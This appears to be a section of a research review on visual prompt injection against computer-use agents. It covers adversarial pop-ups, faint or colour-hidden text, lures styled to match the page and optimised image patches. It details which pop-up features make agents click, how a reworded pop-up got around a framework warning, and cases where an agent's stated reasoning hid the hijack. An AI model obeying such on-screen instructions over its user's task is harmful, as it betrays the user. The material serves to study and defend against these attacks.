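Whether 95% accuracy is good enough depends on the rate being measured. If r is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes, then the reported rate is

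r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a judge correctly counts 95% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f). It would measure a true success rate of 50% as 50%, but a true rate of 1% as 5.9%, with most of that coming from failed attacks counted as successes. Such a judge can show that an agent is badly exposed, but not that it is almost safe. Small samples also make low rates hard to establish. Even with a perfect judge, no successes in 50 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

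### Comparing victim models

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. For computer-use agents, that quantity depends on the framework, the agent's privileges, the safeguards around it and the set of attacks. To say that one model is more resistant than another, researchers have to hold all of these fixed.

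*VPI-Bench* reports very different attack success rates for the same model in two agent frameworks. In Anthropic's computer-use framework, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task in 32% of cases on an imitation of Amazon and 46% on an imitation of Messenger. In the Browser Use framework, the rates were 100% and 17%. *VPI-Bench* says Anthropic's built-in defences kept the rates lower in its framework, which fits the Amazon result but not the Messenger one. The two set-ups also differed in the attacks used and in what the agent could reach (local files in one, an online drive in the other), so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

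How safeguards are counted can make a similar difference. Liao and colleagues report a success rate of 7.6% for Operator when its safety checks and confirmation requests count as stopping an attack. This assumes the user reads each request and refuses the bad ones. When the researchers let Operator continue as if the user had approved everything, the rate was 30.9%.

The choice of attacks and the starting point affect the success rate just as much. Across all 864 of Liao's cases, attacks on the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 42.9% of the time. On 50 cases the researchers picked because they worked best against the agents tested, the rate was 100%. Both figures come from runs that began on the page with the injected text. When the agent had to find that page itself, the rate for the same 50 cases fell to 50%.

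Little of the fall from 100% to 50% reflects resistance to the attack. The researchers inspected the 25 failed attacks by hand and found that the agent never reached the page in 15, started the attacker's task but couldn't finish it in 7, and ignored the injected text in only 3. A weak agent can therefore look safe because it fails to reach the attack or can't carry it out.

Chen and colleagues deal with the first of these problems by leaving out runs in which the agent never reached the injected text:

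attack success rate = (full executions + partial executions) ÷ (all tasks − tasks in which the agent never reached the text)

Excluding tasks in which the agent never reached the injected text matters most for MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating interfaces. It failed to reach the text in 53 of 142 tasks, and attacks succeeded in 36. The success rate is therefore 25% across all tasks, but 40% across the 89 in which the model reached the text. For Gemini 3 Pro, which failed to reach the text in only 12 tasks, the same exclusion raises the rate from 61% to 67%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 36 points to 27.

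The correction isn't perfect, because a weak agent probably reaches the text mostly in easier tasks, so the two models are no longer compared on the same tasks. Starting every agent on the attacked page, as Liao and colleagues do in their main tests, keeps the tasks the same but leaves out the navigation history a real agent would have. Either way, it helps to know how many ordinary tasks the agent can complete. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of a different kind of attack, compared three coding agents this way and traced the differences in attack success to execution errors, which also disrupted some of their legitimate work.

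## Experiments with adversarial pop-ups

In a study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, first posted in November 2024 and published in 2025, agents running on five leading models clicked on a malicious pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was on the screen. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure is now dated. The researchers then changed one part of the pop-up at a time, and this part of the study has more lasting value.

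### How the test worked

The researchers use "pop-up" for any clickable malicious image on the screen, including one in an ad slot or an email. Experienced users recognise and ignore these pop-ups, and the researchers wanted to know whether agents would too.

The experiments used deliberately easy tasks from two existing benchmarks. A screenshot agent and a Set-of-Mark agent were each tested on 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps per task. Only a Set-of-Mark agent was tested on 72 web tasks from VisualWebArena, with a limit of 30 steps per task. Agents had already completed the OSWorld tasks in an earlier run without any attack.

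At each step, the test software did the following:

1. It looked for the largest empty rectangle on the screen, clear of text and controls. If there was no room for a box of about 100 by 100 pixels, it skipped the attack for that step.
2. It drew a pop-up there, up to 960 by 540 pixels, in the largest lettering that would fit.
3. For a Set-of-Mark agent, it also gave the pop-up a number and an entry in the text list of elements.
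4. If the agent clicked on the pop-up, the software discarded the click. Nothing opened, and the agent went on to its next step.

The pop-ups filled only empty space and covered nothing the agent needed, so it could have finished all of these tasks without interacting with them.

Each pop-up had three or four parts:

- The attention hook is a few words meant to make the box look relevant. By default it was a short summary of the user's own request, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing that request. For the kettle agent, it would name the purchase of the kettle.
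- The instruction gives the agent a place to click. By default it was the exact centre of the pop-up in screen coordinates or, on VisualWebArena, the pop-up's number.
- The information banner is a strip along the bottom that suggests what the box is for. By default it said "OK", as a button would.
- The ALT descriptor is the pop-up's entry in the text list, so only Set-of-Mark agents received it. By default it repeated the hook and the instruction.

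### Results for the five models

Each cell in the table gives the share of attacked steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up. The brackets show the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, first without pop-ups and then with them.

| Model | Screenshot agent, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark agent, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark agent, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% (18% → 2%) | 91.8% (52% → 8%) | 78.0% (50.0% → 43.1%) |
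| GPT-4o | 95.8% (8% → 6%) | 91.2% (6% → 2%) | 62.1% (63.9% → 45.8%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% (6% → 4%) | 88.7% (18% → 6%) | 70.1% (48.6% → 44.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100.0% (22% → 0%) | 95.3% (44% → 6%) | 78.4% (54.2% → 47.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.0% (22% → 4%) | 94.8% (58% → 10%) | 76.8% (50.0% → 48.6%) |

The 86% is the plain average of these fifteen click rates. Ten of them come from OSWorld, where the average was 92.7%, and five from VisualWebArena, where it was 73.1%. The study's abstract also reports that pop-ups cut task completion by 47% in relative terms, from an average of 34.7% to 18.5%, or about 16 percentage points.

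The average task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 4.8% on OSWorld, but only from 53.3% to 45.8% on VisualWebArena, even though agents there clicked on pop-ups in most steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that more than half of the VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, so an agent with 30 steps available could waste many of them and still finish.

The screenshot agents completed only 6–22% of supposedly easy tasks without any attack, but not knowing what else to do doesn't seem to explain why they clicked on the pop-ups. In the Set-of-Mark results on OSWorld, GPT-4 Turbo completed 52% of its tasks without pop-ups and GPT-4o completed 6%, yet their click rates were almost identical.

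### What each part of the pop-up contributed

The researchers ran the follow-up tests with GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. Each figure is again the share of attacked steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up.

| Version of the pop-up | Screenshot agent, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark agent, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark agent, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
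| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Hook based on a guess at the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Fake virus alert as the hook | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| "Click here" in place of a location | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Random location | 11.8% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Banner that says "advertisement" | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| Empty ALT descriptor | – | 68.1% | 42.9% |
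| ALT descriptor that starts with an advertisement notice | – | 77.1% | 56.9% |

The blank pop-up separates the effect of the words from the effect of having a box on the screen. Agents hardly ever clicked on it, so accidents explain very little of the default rate. A blank box could still get in the way, though. The Set-of-Mark agent's completion rate on OSWorld fell from 52% to 38% with blank pop-ups in view, which suggests that some of the lost performance in the main test came from clutter. (With 50 tasks, that gap is seven tasks, and some of it may be chance.)

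Halving the size made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suppose that size hardly matters as long as the agent can read the text.

To test how much an attacker gains from knowing what the user asked for, the researchers changed the hook to one based on GPT-4o's guess at the user's intention. GPT-4o made the guess from a text description of the screen. The average click rate over the three set-ups fell from 82% to 32%. The researchers think a better guess, perhaps one that drew on the user's browsing history, would work more often.

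The virus alert tests whether urgency alone can make an agent click on a pop-up unrelated to its task. The screenshot agent often clicked to deal with the supposed virus before returning to the task. The Set-of-Mark agents were more cautious, and on VisualWebArena the alert almost never worked on them. These agents also received the alert as text in the element list, and the researchers suggest that safety training on text made them avoid it.

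If the pop-up says only "Click here", it gives no location, and the agent has to find the pop-up itself. The Set-of-Mark agents could do this easily because the box had a number. The screenshot agent's click rate dropped to 11.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to its trouble working out where things are on a screen, so an agent that was better at this might well have clicked more often.

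The random-location version also shows that agents can often obey pop-ups even when the attack success rate is low. It directed agents to a spot that was usually unrelated to the pop-up, so the attack usually counted as a failure even if the agent obeyed. The screenshot agent's click rate was about the same as with "click here", but it completed only 2% of its tasks, compared with 14%. On VisualWebArena, random locations produced the lowest completion rate of any version, 34.7%, because every number belonged to a real element, and clicking on it took the agent somewhere it had to come back from.

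The study concludes that an attacker has relatively little need to know the pop-up's position or the agent's framework. This is reasonable for Set-of-Mark agents, since the OSWorld agent's click rate fell only from 96.1% to 91.8% when the researchers gave it coordinates instead of the pop-up's number. But the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the drop in the screenshot agent's click rate from 93.3% to 11.3%.

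Even when a banner honestly labelled the pop-up as an advertisement, the agent clicked on it in more than half of the steps in every set-up. Real advertising labels are often in smaller print. Emptying the ALT descriptor lowered the click rate by about 20 percentage points in both set-ups, which shows how much the text list adds to the effect of the screenshot. Putting an advertisement notice before the hostile text reduced clicks less than removing the text did. Whether the list described the pop-up as clickable made little difference.

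### What the agents wrote before clicking

These agents write down their reasoning before each action, so the researchers could compare the reasoning with and without a pop-up. In one task, the user wanted to reopen the last closed browser tab. The agent planned to use the keyboard shortcut when there was no pop-up, but with one, it planned to click a button for reopening tabs and cited the pop-up's coordinates. In another task, the agent had to open the first item whose picture showed a computer desktop. It examined the pictures when there was no pop-up, but with one, it restated the task and, without examining any pictures, wrote that the page told it to click a certain element.

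The researchers also read 50 pieces of reasoning from successful attacks on each type of OSWorld agent and noted which parts of the pop-up the agent mentioned.

| Part mentioned | Screenshot agent | Set-of-Mark agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention hook | 2% | 62% |
| Location to click | 88% | 90% |
| "OK" banner | 52% | 6% |

An agent's stated reasoning does not reliably show what influenced it. The screenshot agent mentioned the hook in its reasoning in only 2% of these cases, but its click rate fell by 39 percentage points when the hook contained a guess at the user's task instead of the actual task.

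Sometimes the reasoning contained no trace of the attack. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the user wanted the status of flights from New York to Columbus, and the agent was on an airline's homepage. With and without the pop-up, the agent correctly wrote that it should click the "From" field and enter New York. It then clicked 350 pixels across when there was no pop-up, but 240 pixels across, on the pop-up, when there was one. Its code still labelled that spot as the "From" field.

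The researchers report "some" cases like this but don't give a number. A few could be misplaced clicks, since the screenshot agent also occasionally clicked blank pop-ups. If the pop-ups did cause them, software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of hijacking would find none.

### When the pop-ups failed

Zhang and colleagues went through the failed attacks by hand and found three common situations:

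- The agent looked at its history and decided to wait, or declared the task finished or impossible.
- The user wanted a piece of information that was already on the page. A pop-up that repeated the question was then less useful to the agent than the answer beside it.
- The user had named a familiar tool, such as the terminal. With a terminal window open, the agent tended to type the command straight away, which the researchers put down to heavy training on code.

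More generally, the agents resisted when the screen offered a next action that they were more confident about than the pop-up.

Click rates fell when the pop-ups began only after the seventh step, from 93.3% to 80.4% for the screenshot agent and from 91.8% to 88.1% for the Set-of-Mark agent. The researchers suspect that a history of normal steps helped the agents stay on task. The comparison is a little uneven, because tasks that ended within seven steps never included an attack.

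### How far the 86% depends on the set-up

The default attacker knows the user's exact request, the pop-up's position and, on VisualWebArena, the number that the agent's framework assigned to the pop-up. An advertiser would normally know none of these. The follow-up tests mostly removed one advantage at a time, so they don't give a success rate for an attacker who has to guess the task, can't supply a location and must label the pop-up as an advertisement. For the screenshot agent, removing the location alone lowered the rate to 11.3%.

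The discarded clicks make the result harder to interpret. In real use, a click might open a malicious site or start a download, so Zhang and colleagues argue that their completion figures greatly understate the harm. But many attacks need more than a click. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran the pop-ups from VPI-Bench against an agent using the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent started on the attacker's task in 98.8% of 171 runs and completed it in 35.1%. An 86% click rate is closer to a measure of attacks started than of attacks completed.

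Choosing easy tasks probably didn't inflate the click rate, and harder tasks might have produced even more clicks. The agents resisted the pop-ups best when the next action was obvious, which should happen more often in easy tasks.

Counting steps instead of tasks matters little when the rate is high, because an agent that clicks in nearly every step has also clicked at least once in nearly every task. It matters more at low rates, as in the trial mentioned earlier, where the agent clicked in 5.9% of steps and 32% of tasks. In that trial the framework repeated a warning about pop-ups at every step. When the researchers reworded the pop-up to get around the warning, the agent clicked in 10.4% of steps and 44% of tasks. Fifteen independent steps would have given

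1 − (1 − 0.104)¹⁵ ≈ 81%

Short tasks and clustered clicks probably explain the gap. The researchers' charts of the default attack show agents getting stuck on pop-ups and clicking them repeatedly.

### The attack against later models

Other researchers have since used the pop-ups to test defences, as in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025), or as a baseline for new attacks. The original experiment can no longer be repeated in full because Anthropic has withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three papers from 2026 give rates for newer models. *MIRAGE*, by Dai, Ma and colleagues, compares the pop-ups with its own attack, which uses altered images. (The study of mobile apps described earlier is a separate work with the same name.) *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, by Saban, checks whether published attacks still work. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, by Ding, Zhai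 and colleagues, includes 50 tasks with a redesigned pop-up.

| Test | Models | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Five models from 2024 | A click on the pop-up, per attacked step | 62–100% |
| *MIRAGE* | GPT-5.4; Gemini 2.5 Pro | The attacker's exact action on the exact element, per task | 3.1%; 2.5% |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | A further move towards the attacker's goal, per run | 1 in 30 |
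| Ding and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5; Claude Opus 4.5 | A click that accepts the pop-up in any of three runs, per task | 94%; 44% |

The tests in the second and third rows changed what was measured, so their results don't show a drop from 86% to about 3%.

*MIRAGE* uses 163 recorded web screens, each with a user's request and a history of actions, and tests only the agent's next action. In the agent framework, SeeAct, the model first describes the action in words and then matches it to an element in the page's HTML. The paper reports two attack success rates. ASR₁ counts replies that describe the attacker's chosen action, while ASR₂ requires the exact action and element after matching. On four small open models, the pop-up's ASR₁ was 15.3–29.4% and its ASR₂ was 3.7–9.8%. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro use the stricter ASR₂.

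In the original study, a click anywhere on the pop-up counted as a successful attack. If the pop-up in the new test existed only in the image, an agent could try to click it and find no matching element in the HTML. The researchers also replaced the pop-up's text with their own target action, such as clicking a particular button in an advertisement. If that removed the summary of the user's request, the new pop-up was close to the weakest versions in the original study, which worked in 1.1% and 8.0% of steps on VisualWebArena.

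In these tests, a plain written instruction on the page, without the pop-up design, also worked against GPT-5.4, succeeding 13.5% of the time on the stricter measure. The pop-up was one of the baselines competing with the paper's own method, although the researchers say they chose settings that favoured each baseline.

Saban compares the original 86% with a result of 1 in 30 and describes this class of attack as "effectively shut" on current leading models. However, the 30 runs used pop-ups from VPI-Bench, not those of Zhang and colleagues. An attack counted as successful if the agent went to an outside address where it could send data, typed in credentials, or submitted the pop-up's form. Saban calls this measure generous because the agent didn't have to finish the attack, but it is stricter than the original, which required only a click. The sample is also small, so one success in 30 is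 compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

The test by Ding and colleagues resembles the original more closely. It also runs on OSWorld, gives the Claude agents 15 steps, and measures success by where the agent clicks. A model writes each pop-up to suit the current task, and each pop-up has one option to accept and one to reject. Six open models accepted the pop-up in 92–100% of tasks.

A task counts towards those rates if the agent accepted the pop-up in any of three runs, which raises them. If the runs were independent and all tasks equally easy to attack, 94% would correspond to about 61% per run for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 44% to about 18% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, a pop-up that fitted the task fooled a leading model from late 2025 more often than not. The two Claude models faced the same 50 tasks under the same rules, so the gap between them is much better evidence of a difference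 in resistance than any comparison with the 86% from 2024.

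## Experiments on what makes on-screen text effective

Injected text works only if the model reads it and then acts on it. If r is the share of cases in which the model reads the text, and a is the share of those cases in which it acts on what it read, then, leaving accidental clicks aside,

attack success rate = r × a

The lettering in the pop-up experiments was large, so changing the words mostly affected *a*. Other researchers have varied the lettering, its visibility to people, and how well it fits the page. Few of them measured *r* and *a* separately, so it takes care to tell which one a result reflects.

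### Size, blur and contrast

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) changed how text looked while keeping its words the same. They took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection that includes harmful requests phrased to get around a model's safety training, and printed each in black on a white 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. They gave each image to four vision-language models with a neutral request to follow the instructions in it. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model had complied with the harmful request.

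The models were answering as chatbots rather than operating computers, and the text didn't have to compete with a user's task. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about agents, because a model that refuses to explain how to plan a crime might still click on an innocent-looking link. The effect of text size should carry over best, since a model has to be able to read an instruction to follow it.

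| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6-pixel letters | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8-pixel letters | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10-pixel letters | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 12-pixel letters | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| Image, 20-pixel letters | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 28-pixel letters | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
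| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

The attack success rate rises steeply as letters grow to about 10 pixels and then levels off, which fits the finding that halving a pop-up's size made little difference. A second test of 20-pixel letters, run as the baseline for another experiment, gave a rate of 43.4% for Qwen instead of 48.2%, so differences of a few points between readable sizes are probably noise.

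The threshold applies to the image the model receives, which may be smaller than the one on the user's screen. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* that most agents resize screenshots to fit the model's input. If a framework halves the width and height, 12-pixel letters reach the model at 6 pixels, and the agent may be unable to read small print that the user can. An agent with a zoom action could still read it.

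Balakrishnan and colleagues also distorted the 20-pixel images.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Half the contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| 30° rotation | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
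| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Only rotation and heavy blur made a large difference. The paper describes Claude as less affected by rotation, but Claude's rate fell by more than half, a slightly larger proportional drop than Mistral's. These distortions matter more for robots that read signs through a camera than for computer-use agents, because text on a screen is normally upright and sharp. Changes an attacker might make to on-screen text, such as paler lettering or a different colour scheme, had little effect.

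### Image against typed text

In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, putting a request in an image never worked clearly better than typing it. The image form was much weaker on GPT-4o and Claude, a little weaker on Mistral, and about equal on Qwen. Some earlier work had suggested that images help requests get past a model's safety training. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite *FigStep* (2025), which reported 82.5% success against open models with this method.

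The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of prompt. In 229 of the 1,000 prompts, the attack was a GCG string, a run of seemingly meaningless characters that a program has tuned to break a model's defences. On GPT-4o, these prompts worked 76.4% of the time as typed text and 4.9% as images, and they account for more than half of the model's total gap. The images probably work less often because the program tunes the string as a sequence of typed tokens, and a picture of the string reaches the model in a different form.

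An attacker writing for a web page would use ordinary sentences, so the prompts in plain English are a better guide. When TAP prompts, in which one model keeps rewording a request until another complies, were shown as images instead of text, their success rate on GPT-4o fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. The rate for conventional jailbreak prompts on Claude fell from 42.8% to 21.0%. The image form seems to give these models some protection against readable sentences, but it only cut the success rates by about half, while GPT-4o's overall rate fell fivefold.

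### Can a measure of the image predict success?

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict which images would work. An embedding model converts a text or picture into a long list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists. If u is the list for the image and v is the list for the same words as typed text, with both scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

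d = ‖u − v‖

A small distance d suggests that the picture conveys the typed words well. The researchers compared the average distance at each of 12 font sizes with the attack success rate. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the distance was smaller. The correlations were between −0.71 and −0.80 with one embedding model, JinaCLIP, and between −0.81 and −0.93 with another, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Under the distortions, JinaCLIP's correlations were between −0.72 and −0.89.

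Each of these apparently strong correlations is based on about a dozen averages, and the smallest letters strongly influence them. As letter size increased from 10 to 28 pixels, JinaCLIP's distance fell from 1.192 to 1.090, more than half of its total fall. Success against Claude also fell, from 21.6% to 18.0%, although the correlation would predict a rise.

The distance d also failed to predict which kinds of prompt would work best. GPTFuzz prompts, which a program makes by mutating known jailbreaks, had the smallest average distance (1.07) but never worked as images on GPT-4o. TAP prompts had a distance of 1.12 and worked 38.4% of the time. So d is a reasonable measure of whether a model can read the text, but a poor guide to which readable text it will obey. Calculating d also requires a typed copy of the words, which a defender could check directly.

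### Text that people can hardly see

People and models don't have the same threshold for legibility. When an app draws partly transparent text over a screen, each pixel of the lettering gets the value

α × text colour + (1 − α) × background colour

where α is the opacity. For black letters (0) on a white background (255) at 2% opacity, the result is about 250. A person would struggle to see a difference of five levels out of 255, but the screenshot records it exactly.

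In the phone study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues displayed a neutral phrase at five opacities from 2% to 20% and asked six models to read it, 20 times at each level.

| Model | 2% opacity | 5% opacity | 8–20% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4V | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

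The models failed in only 4 of 600 trials. Even AutoGLM-Phone, a 9-billion-parameter model designed mainly for Chinese, read the faintest English text nine times out of ten.

The evidence about what people notice is weaker. The researchers cite earlier work for the claim that people typically miss text below about 5% opacity, and they don't report testing it with viewers. They describe text at 20% opacity only as inconspicuous during a brief look. The claim that text is invisible to people but legible to models therefore applies to the lower end of the opacity range, and probably depends on the display and background.

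Zhang and colleagues found two ways to hide content from people but not from models. Agents always recognised a short command hidden behind a phone's rounded corner. The second method relies on human vision being less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. The researchers altered only the colour information in an image so that it looked plain white to a person, but a model still recognised the WeChat icon in it.

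All of these tests measured r. The overlay contained no instruction to obey, and the corner test counted recognising the command as success. Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave out how to word an effective instruction and present their attacks as ways of delivering one. Their evidence that an agent will act on faint text is the WeChat demonstration, in which a GPT-4o agent obeyed a barely visible notice telling it to wait.

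If r is close to 1 even for faint text, the success rate of faint text should be close to a, the rate for the same words in plain view. That assumes a model treats faint and normal text alike, which these experiments didn't test. Hiding a weak instruction probably wouldn't make it more effective, so the fake user commands that most models ignored in the experiments by Ye and colleagues would presumably fail at 2% opacity too. Faintness mainly helps the attacker by keeping the user from noticing the text.

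### Fitting in with the page

An attacker can also leave the text visible but make it match its surroundings. *MIRAGE*, the study of mobile apps described earlier, tests this with 1,111 altered screenshots. Software found a spot in each screenshot where user-written content would appear, wrote a lure that suited the page and the attacker's goal, and drew it in the app's style. A reviewing model rejected lures that read like blunt commands. The success rates of 23–30% given earlier break down by model as follows.

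| Victim model | Attack success rate per screenshot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2% | 27.5–32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 26.3–31.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% | 26.0–31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% | 22.6–27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% | 20.6–25.5% |

The rates are close together, although none of the five was a leading model when the paper appeared. What the attacker wanted the agent to do mattered much more than which model was driving it. The paper sorts eleven goals into three groups:

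- Getting the agent to wait, swipe, open an outside link or type an answer worked best. GPT-4o mini obeyed lures to wait in 88% of cases. Such text resembles the ordinary guidance that apps give their users.
- Getting the agent to tap something else in the same app, follow an account, grant a permission or end the task early worked 17–26% of the time. Here the user's request pulled the agent in another direction.
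- Getting the agent to go back, press and hold, or enter the attacker's text worked least often. User-written content rarely prompts such actions, and many screens had no box to type in.

The paper reports a spread of about 82 percentage points between goals, compared with 23 between apps and 6 between sizes of Qwen model. The 82-point spread seems to depend on GPT-4o mini's 88%, while the 23-point gap compares averages over all five models, so the paper probably exaggerates how much more goals matter than apps. Its explanation for the first group is still plausible, since models that are good at following helpful guidance may be easy to mislead with text that imitates it.

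More seriously, the researchers didn't measure how often the agents would have chosen the attacker's action without the lure. They also wrote the user's requests so that at least three places on the screen were reasonable to tap, including every place a lure could go. An agent choosing at random among three such places would tap the lure a third of the time, which is more than the 17–26% in the second group. Some of those successes may have come from an ambiguous request rather than obedience to the attacker. Ambiguity doesn't explain the 88% for waiting, since an agent has little reason to wait unless instructed to.

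A comparison on a smaller sample gives better evidence that the wording mattered. When the researchers replaced the tailored lures with a fixed template for each goal, the success rate fell from 33% to 21% for GPT-4o mini and from 24% to 10% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers suggest that the template text looked like a system banner, which was out of place in a comment or review. Placement mattered about as much. Putting the lure in the largest block of text on the screen, instead of a place chosen for user-written content, lowered the success rate by 12 points on both models. The baseline for these comparisons was only 100 screenshots, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

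The result agrees with the pop-up experiments, where a summary of the user's own request worked better than a guess at it.

### Whether a visual filter can catch it

The visual polish of on-screen text seems to matter much less than whether its meaning suits its surroundings. The near-zero correlation between realism and success mentioned earlier (−0.03) is based on realism scores that a language model gave the screenshots. Those scores bunched near the top of the scale and tended to be about a point higher than people's scores. Human raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Scores this noisy could hide a modest correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

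People also rated *MIRAGE*'s screenshots as more realistic than those of an earlier attack, AgentHazard (3.02 versus 2.52 on a five-point scale). Yet AgentHazard's success rate was 5 to 21 percentage points higher on the three apps that both covered. This shows that an attack can succeed without looking polished, but not that a cruder appearance helps, because the two attacks used different screenshots and a different range of goals.

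If an attack's success doesn't depend on how polished it looks, a filter that rejects badly drawn screens is no more likely to stop the attacks that work than the ones that fail. The researchers tried such a filter by asking Qwen3-VL-8B whether each screenshot was an authentic, unmodified app screen. It flagged 652 of the 1,111 attacked screens (58.7%), but also 35 of the 96 clean ones (36.5%).

Those rates would be unworkable in practice. If an agent saw 10,000 screens and 100 of them contained an attack, the filter would catch about 59 attacks and raise about 3,600 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be genuine. Counting only its most confident classifications barely helped, as the filter then caught 47.2% of attacks and still flagged 33.3% of clean screens.

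The filter would probably do worse against a real attacker. The researchers made their screenshots with an image-editing model, which can leave small flaws in the lettering or background. A real comment has no such flaws because the app draws every comment the same way, so the filter could detect it only by its wording. The filter caught lures to end the task (78%) and to wait (70%) more often than lures to follow an account (41%), which the researchers attribute to phrasing in the first two that sounded unlike normal app content.

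### Attacks that need no readable sentence

An attacker can also steer an agent with images that contain no human-readable instructions. In one method, a program chooses many small changes to a picture's pixels to push the model towards a particular output. Aichberger and colleagues call the results malicious image patches and describe how they might spread through social media posts, advertisements, PDFs or desktop wallpapers. The attacker controls only a small part of the screen and doesn't know what will surround it. To do serious harm, the patch must get the model to write a series of commands in the exact format the agent's software accepts.

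Aichberger and colleagues report patches that kept working with new user requests, new screen layouts and several models. The instruction never appears as text, so a filter that checks for suspicious wording can't detect it.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to cause a single wrong click. Their attacker controls one picture on a page, such as a product photo or profile picture, and wants the agent to choose the item that picture belongs to. To prepare the picture, the attacker needs full access to a copy of the model and to the agent's code. While the agent is running, the attacker can't change anything else on the page or see the user's exact request.

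The researchers used 2,250 tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack, so every success meant the attack had changed the agent's decision. Across four agent set-ups, the browser clicked the attacker's item in 85.4–96.2% of the targeted steps, averaging 91.9%. The researchers also ran tasks to the end with one of the agents, SeeAct, and 86.9% finished with the attacker's choice bought, booked or selected. That rate was lower on home-services sites (65.3–75.5%, depending on the model), where the pictures are often smaller. Moving the picture or changing its neighbours reduced how often SeeAct clicked the attacker's item by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points.

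For comparison, Han and colleagues added a readable instruction to the text of the attacker's item, and it worked only 4.8–9.6% of the time. But all the models tested were older open ones, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, and the attacker could use each model's inner workings to optimise the pictures, so this doesn't mean that optimised pictures are generally stronger than words.

The picture was also much less effective on unrelated models. It worked 81.2–93.5% of the time on close relatives of the model it was made for, such as a newer version, but only 4.5–23.8% of the time on models with a different design. Aichberger's finding that a patch can work on several models doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because an attacker may be able to optimise one patch against several known models and still fail on an unknown one. AgentHijack's optimised patches succeeded much less often, but the attack's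 goal was harder than a single click.

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added ordinary, harmless interface icons to 885 screenshots as decoys to make agents click in the wrong place. A vision-language model suggested which icons to add and where, in up to five rounds of three attempts each. An attacker only needs to see where a model clicks, and doesn't need access to the victim model's inner workings.

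The researchers call this a black-box attack, a term that describes only the attacker's access to the model. The software that placed the icons knew the user's instruction and the exact position of the correct target, and it could put icons almost anywhere else on the screen. Han's attacker controls much less of the page but needs to know far more about the model.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models and counted two kinds of attack success: misses, which are clicks anywhere outside the correct target, and decoy hits, which are clicks on one of the added icons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the nine models in the main comparison, with a miss rate of about 22%. The miss rate reached 52% for two small specialist models and was as high as 89% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had found the correct target on only 11% of the original screenshots, so its result is based on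 about 100 cases.

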